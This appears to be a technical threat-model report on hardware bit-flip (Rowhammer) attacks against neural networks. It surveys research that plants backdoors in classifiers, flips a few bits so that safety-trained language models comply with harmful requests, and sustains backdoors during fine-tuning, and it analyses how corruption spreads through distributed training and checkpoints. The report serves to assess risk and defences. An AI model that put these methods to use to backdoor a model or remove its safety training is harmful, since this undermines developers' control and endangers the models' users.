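| Tol and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1,475 | 96.2% | 7.2 | Matched to weak cells in real memory |
| Li and colleagues, OneFlip | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 99.96% | 0.01 | Flips shown on DDR3 and DDR4 |
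| Li and colleagues, OneFlip | Vision transformer, ImageNet | 1 | 99.3% | 0.003 | Flips shown on DDR3 and DDR4 |
| Li and colleagues, SoleFlip | Average over three image sets | 1 | 98.9% | 0.0 | Flips shown on two machines |
| Roy and colleagues | ResNet-20 (8-bit), CIFAR-10 | 70–86 | About 90% | About 5 | Three DDR4 modules |
| Roy and colleagues | VGG-16 (8-bit), CIFAR-10 | 201–434 | Over 90% | About 2 | Three DDR4 modules |

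Some of these rates also overstate the effect of the flips. Roy and colleagues use a visible patch that covers about a tenth of the image. On ResNet-20, before any bits were flipped, the patch sent 49 percent of images to the chosen class in the 32-bit version and 62 percent in the 8-bit version. The flips added only 30 to 40 percentage points.

All of these models are tiny by current standards. Even the vision transformer is thousands of times smaller than Reflection's Beam. None of the memory in the table was GPU memory.

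### Bit flips in language models

*PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest result on real GPU memory. The team targeted ten open language models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, all trained to refuse harmful requests. Flipping 5 to 25 chosen bits made the models comply with 80 to 98 percent of such requests and left their general abilities mostly intact. The team then carried out the attack on an RTX A6000 with ECC off, where they used only two weak cells to make five models comply with 69 to 91 percent of harmful requests.

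The search was harder than for an image classifier. Flips that helped individually could stop helping when combined, so the team had to choose them one at a time and re-measure after each. Finding 25 bits in a 7-billion-weight model took about nine days on one GPU, and would have taken about 177 without the team's shortcuts.

The altered model has no trigger, so these success rates are not attack success rates in the sense used for backdoors. It answers harmful requests from anyone, and a routine safety test on the running copy would expose it. The attack does show that flipping a handful of bits can change a specific, trained behaviour in a model of useful size. A backdoor would need the same kind of change, but confined to inputs that contain the trigger.

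Other attacks on language models aim to damage them. *SBFA* (2025) describes one that breaks a model with a single bit flip, whether its weights are stored as floating-point numbers or integers. Storing weights as integers therefore gives less protection than it did in the small classifiers of 2019. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) describes a complete attack that starts with remote access to a host and ends with one flipped bit in the model file loaded there. *SilentStriker* (2025) looks for flips that make a model worse without making its output obviously broken. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) targets mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, and makes them generate output endlessly.

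A few recent attacks come closer to a backdoor by trying to produce particular outputs. Researchers usually call these attacks *targeted*. On image classifiers the term often implies a trigger, as in *Your Scale Factors Are My Weapon*, which describes an attack on vision transformers. For language models, *TFL* (2026) describes a targeted attack that changes at most 50 bits, all in the last layer, and draws on about 5.5 million weak cells that the researchers had mapped in their test machine's memory. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) extends the idea to agents, which an attacker can interfere with at more than one point because they work in several stages. There is still much less evidence for language models than for image classifiers, and in 2026 Roy and colleagues described backdoors in transformer-based language models as an emerging area of research.

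### What the attacker needs

Nearly all of these attacks start from an exact copy of the victim's weights. That is realistic when a company serves an open model, but not when a developer's model is unreleased, unless the attacker has already stolen it. But Coalson and colleagues found that flips chosen on one model often worked on another with the same design and pretraining, and *Invisible Hands* (2025) presents a way to steer language models without knowing their weights, gradients or data. *One-bit Flip is All You Need* (Dong, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker who can influence training can help produce a model that looks normal but misbehaves after one flip. According to Li and colleagues, that method makes the model misclassify one chosen image, so it isn't a general backdoor.

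An attacker who spends three days preparing a flip also needs the weights to stay the same during that time, but in training the optimizer changes them every few seconds.

The attacker must also run a program on the same machine and get the right part of the model stored in the right weak cells. The backdoors in the table consist almost entirely of isolated flips, which ECC would repair. Coalson and colleagues also assume that ECC is off. Li and colleagues themselves judged the practical risk of OneFlip to be low, because many companies keep their models private and sharing a machine with the victim is hard to arrange.

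### Why reloading the model removes the change

A server that runs a finished model reads the weights from storage into memory and never writes them back. Rowhammer changes the copy in memory without a write instruction, so the operating system doesn't detect the change or update the file. When the server next reads the file, the original bits replace the flipped one.

Restarting the program may not remove the backdoor. Operating systems keep recently used files in spare memory to save time. Tol and colleagues corrupted the cached copy of the model file, which the system then kept supplying to the victim. The backdoor lasts until the system discards that copy and reads the file again.

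This makes the backdoor short-lived but hard to investigate. An auditor who reloads the model gets a clean copy, and the evidence is gone. During training, however, checkpoints can preserve a flip in the master weights.

### How well the defences hold up

The first defences limited the damage a single flip could do. Hong and colleagues capped the activations in AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier, which cut the share of vulnerable weights from 47 to 3 percent but also cut accuracy from 57 to 40 percent. A looser cap kept the accuracy and left about 5 percent of weights vulnerable. Converting a small digit classifier to 8-bit integers eliminated its vulnerability to single damaging flips. But Tol and colleagues and SoleFlip both later showed that bit flips can still plant backdoors in integer models.

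Tol and colleagues tested several other defences against their own attack. Reducing every weight to a single bit worked, because the model then filled only 65 pages of memory and they could change just one bit in each, but it made the model less accurate. Another method, which spreads the effect of a corrupted weight over its neighbours, lowered the attack success rate from 91 to 33 percent when the attacker didn't know about it. The rate rose to 94 percent when they planned the flips around the defence. Rechecking a suspicious answer with the same model didn't help, since the flipped bit was still there the second time.

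Retraining the model briefly before the attack makes the attacker's planned changes less likely to work. After Li and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 model for one to five further passes through the data, the average attack success rate fell to about 13 percent, even though they let the attacker try other bits in the same weight. The best combination of weight and trigger still exceeded 99 percent, but they found it by testing every combination on the retrained model. An attacker without a copy of that model would have to guess.

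Tools that search a model for backdoors have done poorly. Neural Cleanse, for example, finds the smallest trigger that would push images into each class and flags any class whose trigger is unusually small. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* shows that the triggers Neural Cleanse recovered for the class SoleFlip targeted looked just like those for the other classes. Such tools must also examine the copy of the model in memory rather than a fresh copy from storage.

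Keeping the model away from weak cells is more promising. Roy and colleagues mapped the weak pages on one module and barred the model from using them. Accuracy returned to 91 percent, and the attack success rate fell to what the trigger patch achieved alone. But the operator loses those pages, which would be 61 percent of the memory on the team's worst module. Yan, Qiu and Zhang argue that existing defences each cover only particular attacks and platforms. They propose adding random dummy operations while the model runs, to protect its code as well as its weights.

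The simplest check is to compare the weights in memory with a trusted copy. Tol and colleagues estimate that one checksum scheme would slow ResNet-20 by about 40 percent if it covered every bit on every query. Occasional checks take less computation, but Li and colleagues object that an attacker could flip a bit between two of them. The next check would still find the flip unless the attacker had reversed it, and most of the weak cells that Hu and colleagues mapped on a GPU flip in only one direction. An hourly comparison would therefore limit most backdoors to about an hour. The comparison works only if the weights are constant, so a developer can use it on a finished model but not on one in training, where every correct update also changes the weights.

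## Can a bit-flip backdoor survive in a model that is still being trained?

Researchers have planted lasting backdoors by flipping between 11 and 49 bits in a model's weights during fine-tuning. The models were small image classifiers, the training ran on CPUs rather than GPUs, and the attacker knew which public model the fine-tuning started from. Nobody has published a comparable attack on pretraining.

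The effect of a planned flip is much less predictable during training than in a finished model. The optimizer keeps changing the weights, so the attacker doesn't know their current values and can't calculate exactly what a flip will do. The target bit may also have changed, and a weak memory cell that only turns 0 into 1 is useless if the bit is now 1. Even if the backdoor works at first, later training may erase it.

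### How long a flip lasts in each copy

A flip in the working copy disappears after one step, but the gradients it distorts still change the master weights. Adam limits the damage by dividing each update by a running measure of gradient size. With the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, a single gradient thousands of times too large moves a weight by about six times the learning rate in total, or 0.0006 if the learning rate is 0.0001. This is a small change to one weight, but a badly placed flip can distort the gradients of millions of weights at once.

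Errors in Adam's optimizer state fade at different speeds. An error in the average gradient halves about every seven steps, but one in the average squared gradient can last much longer. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight's average squared gradient makes that average enormous, and since Adam divides by its square root, the weight almost stops learning for more than a thousand steps.

In the master weights, only later updates can undo a flip. Part of each update is usually *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero. If η is the learning rate, λ the decay setting and δ₀ the change made by the flip, then decay alone reduces the change after *t* steps to

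$$\delta_t = \delta_0\,(1-\eta\lambda)^t$$

With a learning rate of η = 0.0001 and weight decay of λ = 0.1, decay removes one part in 100,000 of the change at each step. Half the change remains after about 69,000 steps, or four days at five seconds per step. If the model loses the backdoor much sooner, the gradient updates must be the cause.

Training also takes time to undo a flip. Adam rarely moves a weight by much more than the learning rate in one step, so at a learning rate of 0.0001, reversing a flip that doubled a weight from 0.05 to 0.1 takes at least 500 steps in the same direction. The gradients will push the weight back that consistently only if the flip makes the model worse on its ordinary data. But the backdoor can stop working even if the flipped weight stays where it is, because it also depends on many other weights that keep changing.

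### Preparing flips on a public model

The main demonstration is *DeepVenom* (Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2024). In its scenario, a victim downloads a public image classifier, replaces the last layer to suit a new task and fine-tunes all the weights on clean data. The attacker runs an unprivileged program on the same machine, has the same public model, knows the task and holds about 5 percent of the victim's data. The attacker can roughly follow the training through timing effects in the processor's cache, but doesn't know the learning rate, the optimizer or how long the training will last.

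Attacks designed for finished models fail on a model that is still being trained. The team prepared two such attacks on a local copy, where both worked on more than 93 percent of triggered images. They then applied the same flips at the end of the victim's fine-tuning, but only 51 to 60 percent of the target bits flipped because ordinary training had already changed the others. On a vision transformer, the attacks then worked on at most about 2 percent of triggered images.

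*DeepVenom* avoids this by targeting bits that fine-tuning rarely changes. A weight of 0.05 has to rise to 0.0625 or fall below 0.03125 before any of its exponent bits change, whereas its lowest fraction bits change with almost every update. Fine-tuning moves most weights so little that the lowest exponent bits usually stay the same. Nearly all of the planned flips succeeded.

The team couldn't see the victim's weights, so they chose flips using five copies of the public model, each fine-tuned with a different random last layer. In each copy, they found the neurons just before the last layer that respond most strongly to real images of the attacker's target class. They then designed a trigger patch and chose flips so that the patch would excite those neurons in all five copies. The victim's last layer will have learned to associate similar neurons with that class, so the attacker doesn't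 need to know its weights. Using five copies instead of one raised the success rate on the victim's model by 12 percent on average.

When the bits were flipped only once, the backdoor worked well at first, but by the end of fine-tuning its success rate had dropped to 51.5 percent in VGG-16 and 36.5 percent in ResNet-50. Small changes in the other weights are a more likely cause than the flipped weights returning to their old values. At the victim's learning rate of 0.00002, the roughly 2,000 remaining steps could move a weight by only about 0.04, while flipping one of the chosen exponent bits can change a weight of 0.05 by as much as 0.75.

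The team repeated the attack as training continued. They tested the local copies every 100 steps, and whenever the attack's success rate fell below 97 percent, they calculated more flips and a revised trigger. The attacker then makes the same flips in the victim's memory at about the same stages of training. The first round needed 4 to 20 flips, and most later rounds needed one or two.

| Model and images | Flips | Trigger alone | Trigger and flips | Worst result with other training settings |
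|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, traffic signs | 19 | 18.0% | 98.8% | 92.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 15 | 46.6% | 97.8% | 87.4% |
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 11 | 53.5% | 95.8% | 58.0% |
| ResNet-50, satellite images | 49 | 58.6% | 99.8% | 90.9% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 47 | 1.5% | 97.0% | 72.9% |

The attack succeeded 97.8 percent of the time on average and lowered ordinary accuracy by an average of 0.1 percentage points. The team ran it end to end on machines with DDR3 and DDR4 memory. However, the flips caused only part of the attack's success. On the three ResNet models, the trigger patch alone sent about half of the images to the attacker's class. The vision transformer is the clearest evidence of the flips' effect, because almost all of the attack's success there depended on them.

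### Longer training and higher learning rates

Cai and colleagues tested whether the backdoor would fade after the flips stopped by training two of the finished victim models for another half of the original training time. The backdoor's success rate fell by only 1.3 percent. This is good evidence that repeated rounds of flips produce a more stable backdoor than a single round, but the extra training was short and used the same data and settings as before.

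Changing the learning rate had a larger effect. With Adam, the success rate averaged 98.7 percent over the five models at a learning rate of 0.00001, 97.8 percent at 0.00002 and 85.5 percent at 0.00005. The attacker's own copies used 0.00005, so the drop at that rate can't be due to a mismatch between the attacker's and victim's learning rates. Larger updates probably weaken the backdoor faster. With plain gradient descent instead of Adam, the success rate on the house-number model fell to 58 percent, barely above what the trigger had achieved alone. The attack on that model had only three rounds, which left a long period of training without new flips.

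The attacker also needs a large enough sample of the victim's data. When the attacker had 1 percent of the data instead of 5 percent, the success rate dropped to 48 percent on ResNet-18 and 40 percent on the vision transformer. Timing mattered less, since starting the rounds at almost any point in fine-tuning gave similar results on most models.

As a possible defence, the team limited every weight to the range that its layer had in the public model. This cut the success rate on VGG-16 to 17.7 percent, about the same as for the trigger alone. But an attacker who planned for the limit brought the rate back to 91 percent, though this needed 52 flips instead of 19. The defence would therefore make the attack slower and more conspicuous, but wouldn't stop it.

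The conference reviewers who accepted the paper warned that an attacker could find it hard in practice to share a machine, hold some of the data and follow the training, as the paper assumes. They also noted that the team had tested the full attack only on CPUs.

### Attacking without knowing the task

A follow-up by the same group, *WBP* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), removes the attacker's need to know what the victim is training the model to do. The attack chooses flips using only the public model and some of the data it was trained on. The flips make the model's internal representation of a triggered image as different as possible from that of an ordinary one, so that almost any last layer will misclassify it. The attack succeeded 99.3 percent of the time on average, with as few as 11 flips. However, any wrong answer counted as a success, which is much easier to achieve than one particular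 answer.

Averaging several copies of a model makes the attack harder. In *federated learning*, separate clients train on their own data and a server averages the resulting models. In *Model Poisoning Against Federated Model Adaptation with Chain of Bit-Flips*, Vuillod, Hector and colleagues (2026) attacked one of ten clients, five of which took part in each round. Flips chosen with the *WBP* method failed because averaging reduced each change to a fifth of its size. The team then planned a chain of flips that moves each weight to its target over several rounds. With up to ten flips in each of 19 rounds, this attack had a 94 percent success rate on ResNet-18, again counting any wrong answer as a success.

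Vuillod and colleagues also note that all of these attacks assume that some bits stay the same during training and that changing them affects the backdoor without harming the main task. They point out that *DeepVenom* met this condition by using particularly low learning rates.

Another federated attack needs no program on the machine whose memory it corrupts. *Remote Rowhammer Attack using Adversarial Observations on Federated Learning Clients* (2025) describes manipulating what the clients' sensors pick up so that the server repeatedly updates the same areas of memory, which flips bits. This corrupts a model during training but does not by itself create a backdoor.

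These backdoors are all in image classifiers, but two results suggest the same approach might work on language models. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) chose damaging bits in public language models and flipped the same positions in image-reading models built on them, without looking at the new weights. One selection method found 64 damaging bits in Llama-2-7B, and flipping any one of them cut the accuracy of the derived models by at least half. The same method found no bits that harmful in Gemma-2-2B. Knowing a model's original weights can therefore still help an attacker after substantial further training, at least in damaging the model.

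According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), later fine-tuning easily overwrites backdoors planted through poisoned data. Backdoors written directly into the weights last better. One such method, BadEdit, needed only about 15 example texts, and its backdoors survived fine-tuning in models from GPT-2-XL to the 13-billion-weight Llama 2. But Rowhammer can flip only a few bits, so it can't change weights as freely as BadEdit does.

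### Faults in the arithmetic

An attacker can also corrupt the calculations from which the model learns, instead of changing the weights directly. The effect resembles that of poisoned training data, because the optimizer uses the corrupted results to update the weights, and those updates create the backdoor.

*On the Feasibility of Training-time Trojan Attacks through Hardware-based Faults in Memory* (Cai, Zhang and Yao, 2022) modelled bit flips in the activations of five image classifiers during fine-tuning. The faults added the same distortion whenever a model processed an image of the target class, so the model learned to associate that distortion with the class. The researchers then queried the finished model to search for a trigger. The attack succeeded 99.98 percent of the time on average, and it still worked on VGG-16 when the faults affected only a tenth of the batches.

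Flipping bits in activations during training would be very difficult with Rowhammer. No particular flip has to survive the optimizer's updates, but activations are discarded almost immediately, so the attacker has to keep producing new flips. For VGG-16, the standard attack needed 64 flips per batch, or roughly 500,000 over the whole training run. At the speed Tol and colleagues reached on DDR4, 64 flips would take about 25 seconds, far longer than one batch's activations normally stay in memory.

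*FooBaR* (Breier, Hou and colleagues, 2021) is especially relevant to pretraining because its networks started from random weights. The team simulated faults that made selected neurons output zero for half the training images of a target class. After training, they calculated new images that would bring those neurons to zero without any fault. Between 60 and 100 percent of these images produced the target class when the faults had affected as few as 25 neurons, and ordinary accuracy stayed at about 97 percent. The networks were tiny, though, and learned only to recognise handwritten digits. The attacker also needed some of the trained weights to calculate the images. Breier and colleagues expect the attack to stop working if the victim retrains the network without faults.

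*DeepBaR* (Martínez-Mejía, Solano and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to full-sized image classifiers, simulating similar faults while fine-tuning public ImageNet models. The success rate reached 98.3 percent when the faults hit one of the last layers of VGG-19, but only 7 percent when they hit an early layer. Further training on 1,000 of the attack images reduced the rate to about 5 percent.

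It is less clear how much the faults in *DeepBaR* add. The attacker uses the finished model's weights to adjust each image until the model misclassifies it, and this often works on untampered models too. In the team's comparison, an attack that changes only the input image had a success rate of about 99 percent on the same networks. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues argue that their method needs fewer attempts and leaves less visible noise. That would be an advantage, but a much smaller one than making an otherwise safe model vulnerable.

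### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Secret starting weights are an obstacle in principle to preparing weight flips in advance. Breier and colleagues note that the neurons in a fully connected layer are interchangeable before training. Two runs that start from different random weights will generally develop the same ability in different places. Flips chosen on a private model would therefore hit unrelated weights in the real one, however many private models the attacker trained. An attacker who knew the random seed would still have to repeat the run with the same data in the same order, which would take millions of GPU-hours for a model like Reflection's Beam.

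A stolen checkpoint removes this obstacle by giving the attacker a known starting point, much like the public models in *DeepVenom*. The attacker would still have to work quickly. Coalson and colleagues needed nine days to search a fixed 7-billion-weight model on one GPU. At five seconds per step, a training run makes about 155,000 updates in that time. More GPUs would speed up the search, but Beam has about 70 times as many weights, and the flips would also have to work on weights that training had changed since the theft.

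At a learning rate of 0.0001, 100,000 training steps could in theory move a weight by 10, which is hundreds of times the size of a typical weight. Real movement is far smaller because most updates partly cancel out, but exponent bits are still much less likely to stay the same than in a short fine-tuning job. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which makes the weights more stable. A backdoor inserted then would also have less training left to survive, although the reinforcement learning that follows can last for weeks.

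A backdoor need not disappear during that time. If the trigger never occurs in the training data, no gradient directly corrects the triggered behaviour, and the model forgets it only as a side effect of learning other things. A flip that barely affects ordinary inputs should therefore last longer and be harder to notice. But Adam scales up small gradients, so even a weak effect on ordinary text could move the flipped weight at nearly full speed. None of these experiments measured how long a planted flip lasts in pretraining. The closest, *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), injected random faults into the matrix multiplications of a 60-million-weight language model during 1,000 training steps. Only faults in exponent bits had measurable effects, and they either raised the loss or produced undefined values. The experiment didn't test whether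 chosen faults could make the model learn anything.

Moving the attack from CPUs to GPUs is hard mainly because the attacker has to reach the right memory. Cai and colleagues repeated two of their attacks on an Nvidia A40 GPU, changing the bits in software, and the success rates differed by less than 1.4 percent from those on CPUs, so GPU arithmetic doesn't protect the model. But on a real training cluster, the attacker would have to flip bits in HBM, get past ECC and hit the master weights rather than the working copy. They would also have to place those weights on weak memory cells. *DeepVenom* does this when the training program starts, but every restart could move the weights elsewhere in memory.

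*FooBaR* showed on a very small scale that causing faults in the arithmetic avoids the problem of the secret starting weights. However, the attacker has to recognise the right training examples as they pass through the machine. In the image experiments, the label identified them. Pretraining text has no such labels, so the attacker would need to recognise particular tokens or patterns of activations and cause the same fault each time they appear.

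## How does a corrupted value spread or vanish across thousands of GPUs?

In the fine-tuning attacks, one machine held the whole model, so a flipped weight immediately became part of it. In a large run, thousands of GPUs hold pieces or copies of the model, and a flipped weight can disappear within seconds or reach every GPU at the next step. The outcome depends mostly on whether the affected GPU holds the only master copy of that weight, as it usually does in the memory-saving designs common in large runs.

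### Four ways to divide the work

*Data parallelism* is the default, according to Foreman. Every GPU holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and works on its own share of the batch. The replicas then average their gradients, and each applies the same update to its own weights. Conventional training does this at every step, as *Controlled Periodic Synchronization for Efficient Data-Parallel Training* (2026) explains. The replicas never exchange weights, so they stay identical only because they start identical and calculate the same update each time. A wrong activation therefore distorts one replica's gradient, and the others receive the error only through the average.

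*Tensor parallelism* splits a layer's weight matrices across a group of GPUs. Each GPU multiplies by its own part, and the group combines the partial results before moving on. *FailBench* (2026), which compares how seven training designs cope with failures, notes that losing one GPU breaks the whole group's multiplication. A corrupted weight stays on its GPU, but the results computed from it enter the layer's output for the entire group. These groups are usually small because they exchange data in every layer and need very fast links.

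*Pipeline parallelism* gives each GPU a run of consecutive layers, called a stage. Activations travel forward from stage to stage, and gradients travel back. If an activation goes wrong in the third of eight stages, the error passes through stages four to eight, distorts the loss, and comes back as wrong gradients through all eight. A gradient that goes wrong in stage three on the way back affects only stages three, two and one, because the later stages have already computed theirs. According to *core.distributed.finalize_model_grads*, in Nvidia's documentation for its Megatron training library, the first and last stages also combine their gradients for the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token, so an error in those gradients can pass directly from one end of the model to the other.

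*Expert parallelism* puts the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model, called experts, on different GPUs. A corrupted weight in one expert directly affects only the tokens that pass through it, but later layers can spread the error to other tokens in the same text. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes an accidental case at Meta. In a model with two trillion weights, 32 neighbouring weights in one expert jumped by more than ten million. The engineers knew which server held that expert, so they could trace the fault to a machine.

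Where an error enters a layer also affects how long it lasts. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the activations of two language models with about 130 million weights each. Faults in most places caused large jumps in the loss that later updates gradually smoothed out. Faults in the *queries* and *keys*, the numbers that set how much each token draws on the others, barely moved the loss at the time but left the largest difference at the end. This suggests that a small jump in the loss is poor evidence of small damage, but the experiment corrupted 100,000 values in one step out of every hundred, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a single flip.

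### One error among a thousand replicas

Take 1,000 plain replicas, where each GPU keeps its own full set of weights. If *gᵢ* is the gradient that replica *i* computes for some weight, every replica updates that weight using

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000} g_i$$

When 1,000 replicas average their gradients, an error of size ε in one replica's gradient changes the average by ε/1000, and all the replicas then make the same slightly wrong update. Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani (2023), in *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware*, an account of faults at the AI company Adept, point out that the replicas still agree with one another afterwards. This means nobody can detect the error without repeating the calculation.

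Averaging divides the error by 1,000, but this only helps if the error is moderate, and errors from exponent flips are often larger. In a BF16 gradient of 0.000001, flipping the fifth-lowest exponent bit multiplies the value by 65,536, so the average is still about 66 times the correct gradient. Adam then limits how far the weight moves, and many developers also scale down the whole gradient when it is unusually large.

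A run may also have far fewer than 1,000 replicas. For runs on about 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues settled on 10 to 20 replicas, each with thousands of GPUs. Each replica divides its data among its own GPUs, so an error on one GPU is still heavily diluted. But an error in a replica's combined gradient shrinks only by a factor of 10 to 20.

A flipped weight behaves quite differently. Suppose a flip adds δ to one weight in replica 1. All the replicas then apply the same update *u*, so the difference between replica 1 and any other replica is

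$$(w+\delta+u)-(w+u)=\delta$$

Only weight decay reduces the gap between replica 1's corrupted weight and the correct copies on the other replicas. On a single machine, the gradients would tend to reverse a harmful flip. Here, 999 of the 1,000 gradients come from replicas where the weight is correct, so they contain no such correction. Replica 1 contributes a small correction, but averaging applies it to every replica, so the weight also shifts very slightly on the healthy replicas, where there was no error to correct.

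The flip therefore lasts a long time but has very little effect, because it influences the other replicas only through one gradient in a thousand. It is of little use to an attacker unless the saved model comes from replica 1. A flip in replica 1's optimizer state makes that replica diverge more from the others, because it then computes different updates from the same average gradient.

Some systems average weights as well. In *Agora* (2026), which trains models over the internet partly on volunteers' machines, the replicas regularly average slices of their weights. With 1,000 equally weighted replicas, averaging would shrink the error from a bit flip in one replica to a thousandth of its size and spread that smaller error to every replica.

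### When there is only one master copy

Plain replicas use a lot of memory. In Nvidia's *Distributed Optimizer*, the standard arrangement with a BF16 working copy and FP32 gradients takes 18 bytes per weight on every GPU. The working copy accounts for 2 bytes, the gradient for 4, the master weight for 4 and Adam's two averages for 8. *Sharded data parallelism* splits the last 12 bytes among the *d* GPUs that share the data, which reduces the total to

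$$6+\frac{12}{d}$$

With 1,000 GPUs, that is about 6.01 bytes, a two-thirds reduction that comes from deleting 999 of the 1,000 copies of the master weights and optimizer state.

Each GPU receives the summed gradient for its own slice of the model, updates the master weights in that slice and sends the new working weights to all the others. If a flip on one GPU changes a master weight from 0.05 to 0.1, all 1,000 GPUs will be using 0.1 after the next update. Comparing their working copies won't reveal the error, because they all come from the same faulty master weight.

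Training on a thousand GPUs, each processing different data, dilutes an error in any one gradient, but it doesn't protect a number that only one GPU stores. Designs that keep only one copy of a number save memory, but they leave developers without a second copy to compare it against.

Sharding makes harmful flips easier to reverse because all 1,000 gradients come from a model that contains the flip. If the flip makes the model worse on ordinary text, training pushes the weight back at full strength.

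A flip in one GPU's full working copy distorts only one gradient in a thousand before the next update overwrites that copy. If developers shard the working weights too (*full sharding*), a flip in a stored slice can reach every GPU, though only for that step. Full sharding also rules out the check that Adept used, in which machines compare checksums (short numbers calculated from the data) of their weights and optimizer state, because, as Elsen and colleagues note, no second copy is left to compare.

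Meta uses a compromise called *hybrid sharding*. GPUs within a replica divide up the master weights, but each replica has a complete set. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes replicas of about 4,000 GPUs. A flipped master weight would spread only within its own replica, and the others would still have the correct value. Meta's engineers wanted many small replicas, so that each failure would take out less of the cluster, but every replica needs enough memory for the full state. They also moved some optimizer state from the GPUs to the host servers' ordinary memory. Researchers have caused many more Rowhammer flips in that kind of memory than in HBM.

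All of these paths follow from how the software moves data. The accidental faults at Meta and Adept show that corruption occurs in real clusters, but neither company tried to use it to steer a model.

### Errors in the exchange itself

GPUs often add up their gradients by passing them around a ring. In a ring of three, each GPU divides its gradient into three chunks and sends one to its neighbour, which adds its own values for that chunk and passes the result on. After two passes, each GPU holds the full sum for one chunk. The GPUs then pass these sums around the ring until each has all three.

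An error made while gradients are being added together reaches every machine, and averaging may not dilute it. If one replica's gradient doubles by mistake, the average of 1,000 changes by only about a thousandth, but if the running total doubles just before it is complete, the average roughly doubles too. One fault in a network card or in the GPU circuits that do the adding can therefore have as much effect as the same fault in all 1,000 replicas.

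An error during the second stage reaches only the machines further along the ring. Adept saw this happen when a third of the machines had the same unexpected checksum. Its engineers had expected only the occasional odd machine. One error in a chunk being passed along would produce the shared checksum, but independent faults could not plausibly have done so. In plain data parallelism, the affected machines apply a different update from the rest and remain different afterwards.

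*Identifying and Mitigating Errors in Gradient Aggregation of Distributed Data Parallel Training* shows, mathematically and experimentally, how such errors accumulate. The replicas gradually drift apart, and training slows down or fails to converge. The paper's remedy, PAFT, periodically resynchronizes the replicas' weights, and does so more often when they have drifted further. In tests on an image classifier and the language models GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, it recovered from many of these errors. But PAFT works by correcting differences between replicas, so it would not correct a fault in the adding stage that gives every replica the same wrong total.

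Sharded training already includes a similar repair. The GPUs send out fresh working weights at the end of each update, so an error in that transmission lasts only until the next one. But an error in the gradient total goes into the only master copy of the weights.

Data can also go missing in transit, but training software normally assumes a reliable network that resends lost packets. An attacker who could only drop traffic would therefore mainly slow the run down. *Distributed Training under Packet Loss* (2025) presents a method that tolerates losses without resending everything. It keeps the gradient average unbiased and limits how far the workers' weights can drift apart.

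### What a checkpoint preserves

When replicas hold the same state, only one needs to save it. In Meta's system, one replica writes the weights and optimizer state every 100 steps, about every half hour. With a sharded optimizer, each GPU writes its own slice to shared storage and reads it back when training restarts, according to Nvidia's documentation for its NeMo software.

With 1,000 plain replicas, every replica restarts from a checkpoint that one of them saved. A restart therefore copies a flipped weight to all 1,000 if the flip is in the replica that saved the checkpoint, and erases it otherwise. A random flip has a one in a thousand chance of being in that replica, but an attacker who knew which machines did the saving could target them. With a sharded optimizer, the corrupted slice always enters the checkpoint, because no other GPU has that slice.

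Restoring a checkpoint from before the bit flip removes the corruption, provided that the cause has gone too. Lei and colleagues describe a ByteDance detection system that prompts a return to the previous checkpoint once it confirms a fault. That is enough only if the corruption is recent. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that a faulty GPU corrupts roughly one checkpoint before engineers notice if it visibly disturbs the loss about once in 100 steps, and ten or more if it does so once in 10,000 steps.

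Ten of Reflection's checkpoints for Beam would take up 77 terabytes, which a company like Reflection could afford to store. Knowing how far back to go is harder, because there is no sign of when a backdoor began if it never disturbs the loss.

The developer can also restart with a different arrangement of GPUs. Nvidia's checkpoint format lets a run resume with different tensor and pipeline splits, so a corrupted weight may move to a new machine and a tampered GPU may hold a different part of the model. Rearranging the GPUs doesn't remove changes already in the checkpoint, but it would disrupt an attack that relied on a particular GPU always holding the same weights.

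Many developers protect saved files with hashes, short fingerprints that change if even one bit of the file changes. Nvidia's *core.dist_checkpointing.validation* describes a function that hashes every file in a checkpoint and stores the results in a list. A second function recalculates the hashes and raises an error if any differ. This catches storage damage and crude editing, but the first function reads the files after the system has written them. If a bit flipped earlier, in GPU memory or while the data waited in host memory, the hash is calculated from the wrong value and later checks won't detect the error.

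The list is also stored in the same folder as the checkpoint, so someone who can rewrite the files could recalculate the hashes too, unless the developer signs the list or keeps a copy elsewhere. Another of Nvidia's checks confirms that the slices cover the whole model without overlapping, which would reveal a missing slice but not a wrong number inside one.

Hashing the weights before they leave the GPU would narrow the gap, but the developer would still need a correct hash to compare with. Another replica can provide one if it has its own master copy. Nvidia's *core.utils* includes a function that compares hashes of the weights across replicas. Nvidia doesn't intend it for frequent use, because it first has to copy the weights to the host's processor.

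### Replacing a machine in the middle of a run

In most large runs, one failed GPU stops the whole job. A spare replaces it, and every GPU reloads the last checkpoint. The spare loads the slice of the checkpoint that the failed GPU saved, including any corruption in it. Removing a faulty or tampered GPU therefore prevents further damage but doesn't undo earlier damage to the model.

Full restarts become impractical at the largest scale. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and take up to 10 minutes to recover each time. Meta's system rebuilds only the affected replica while the others continue. The rebuilt replica copies the latest weights and optimizer state from a healthy one and contributes a gradient of zero to the current step. It then applies the same total gradient as the other replicas, which brings it back in sync with them.

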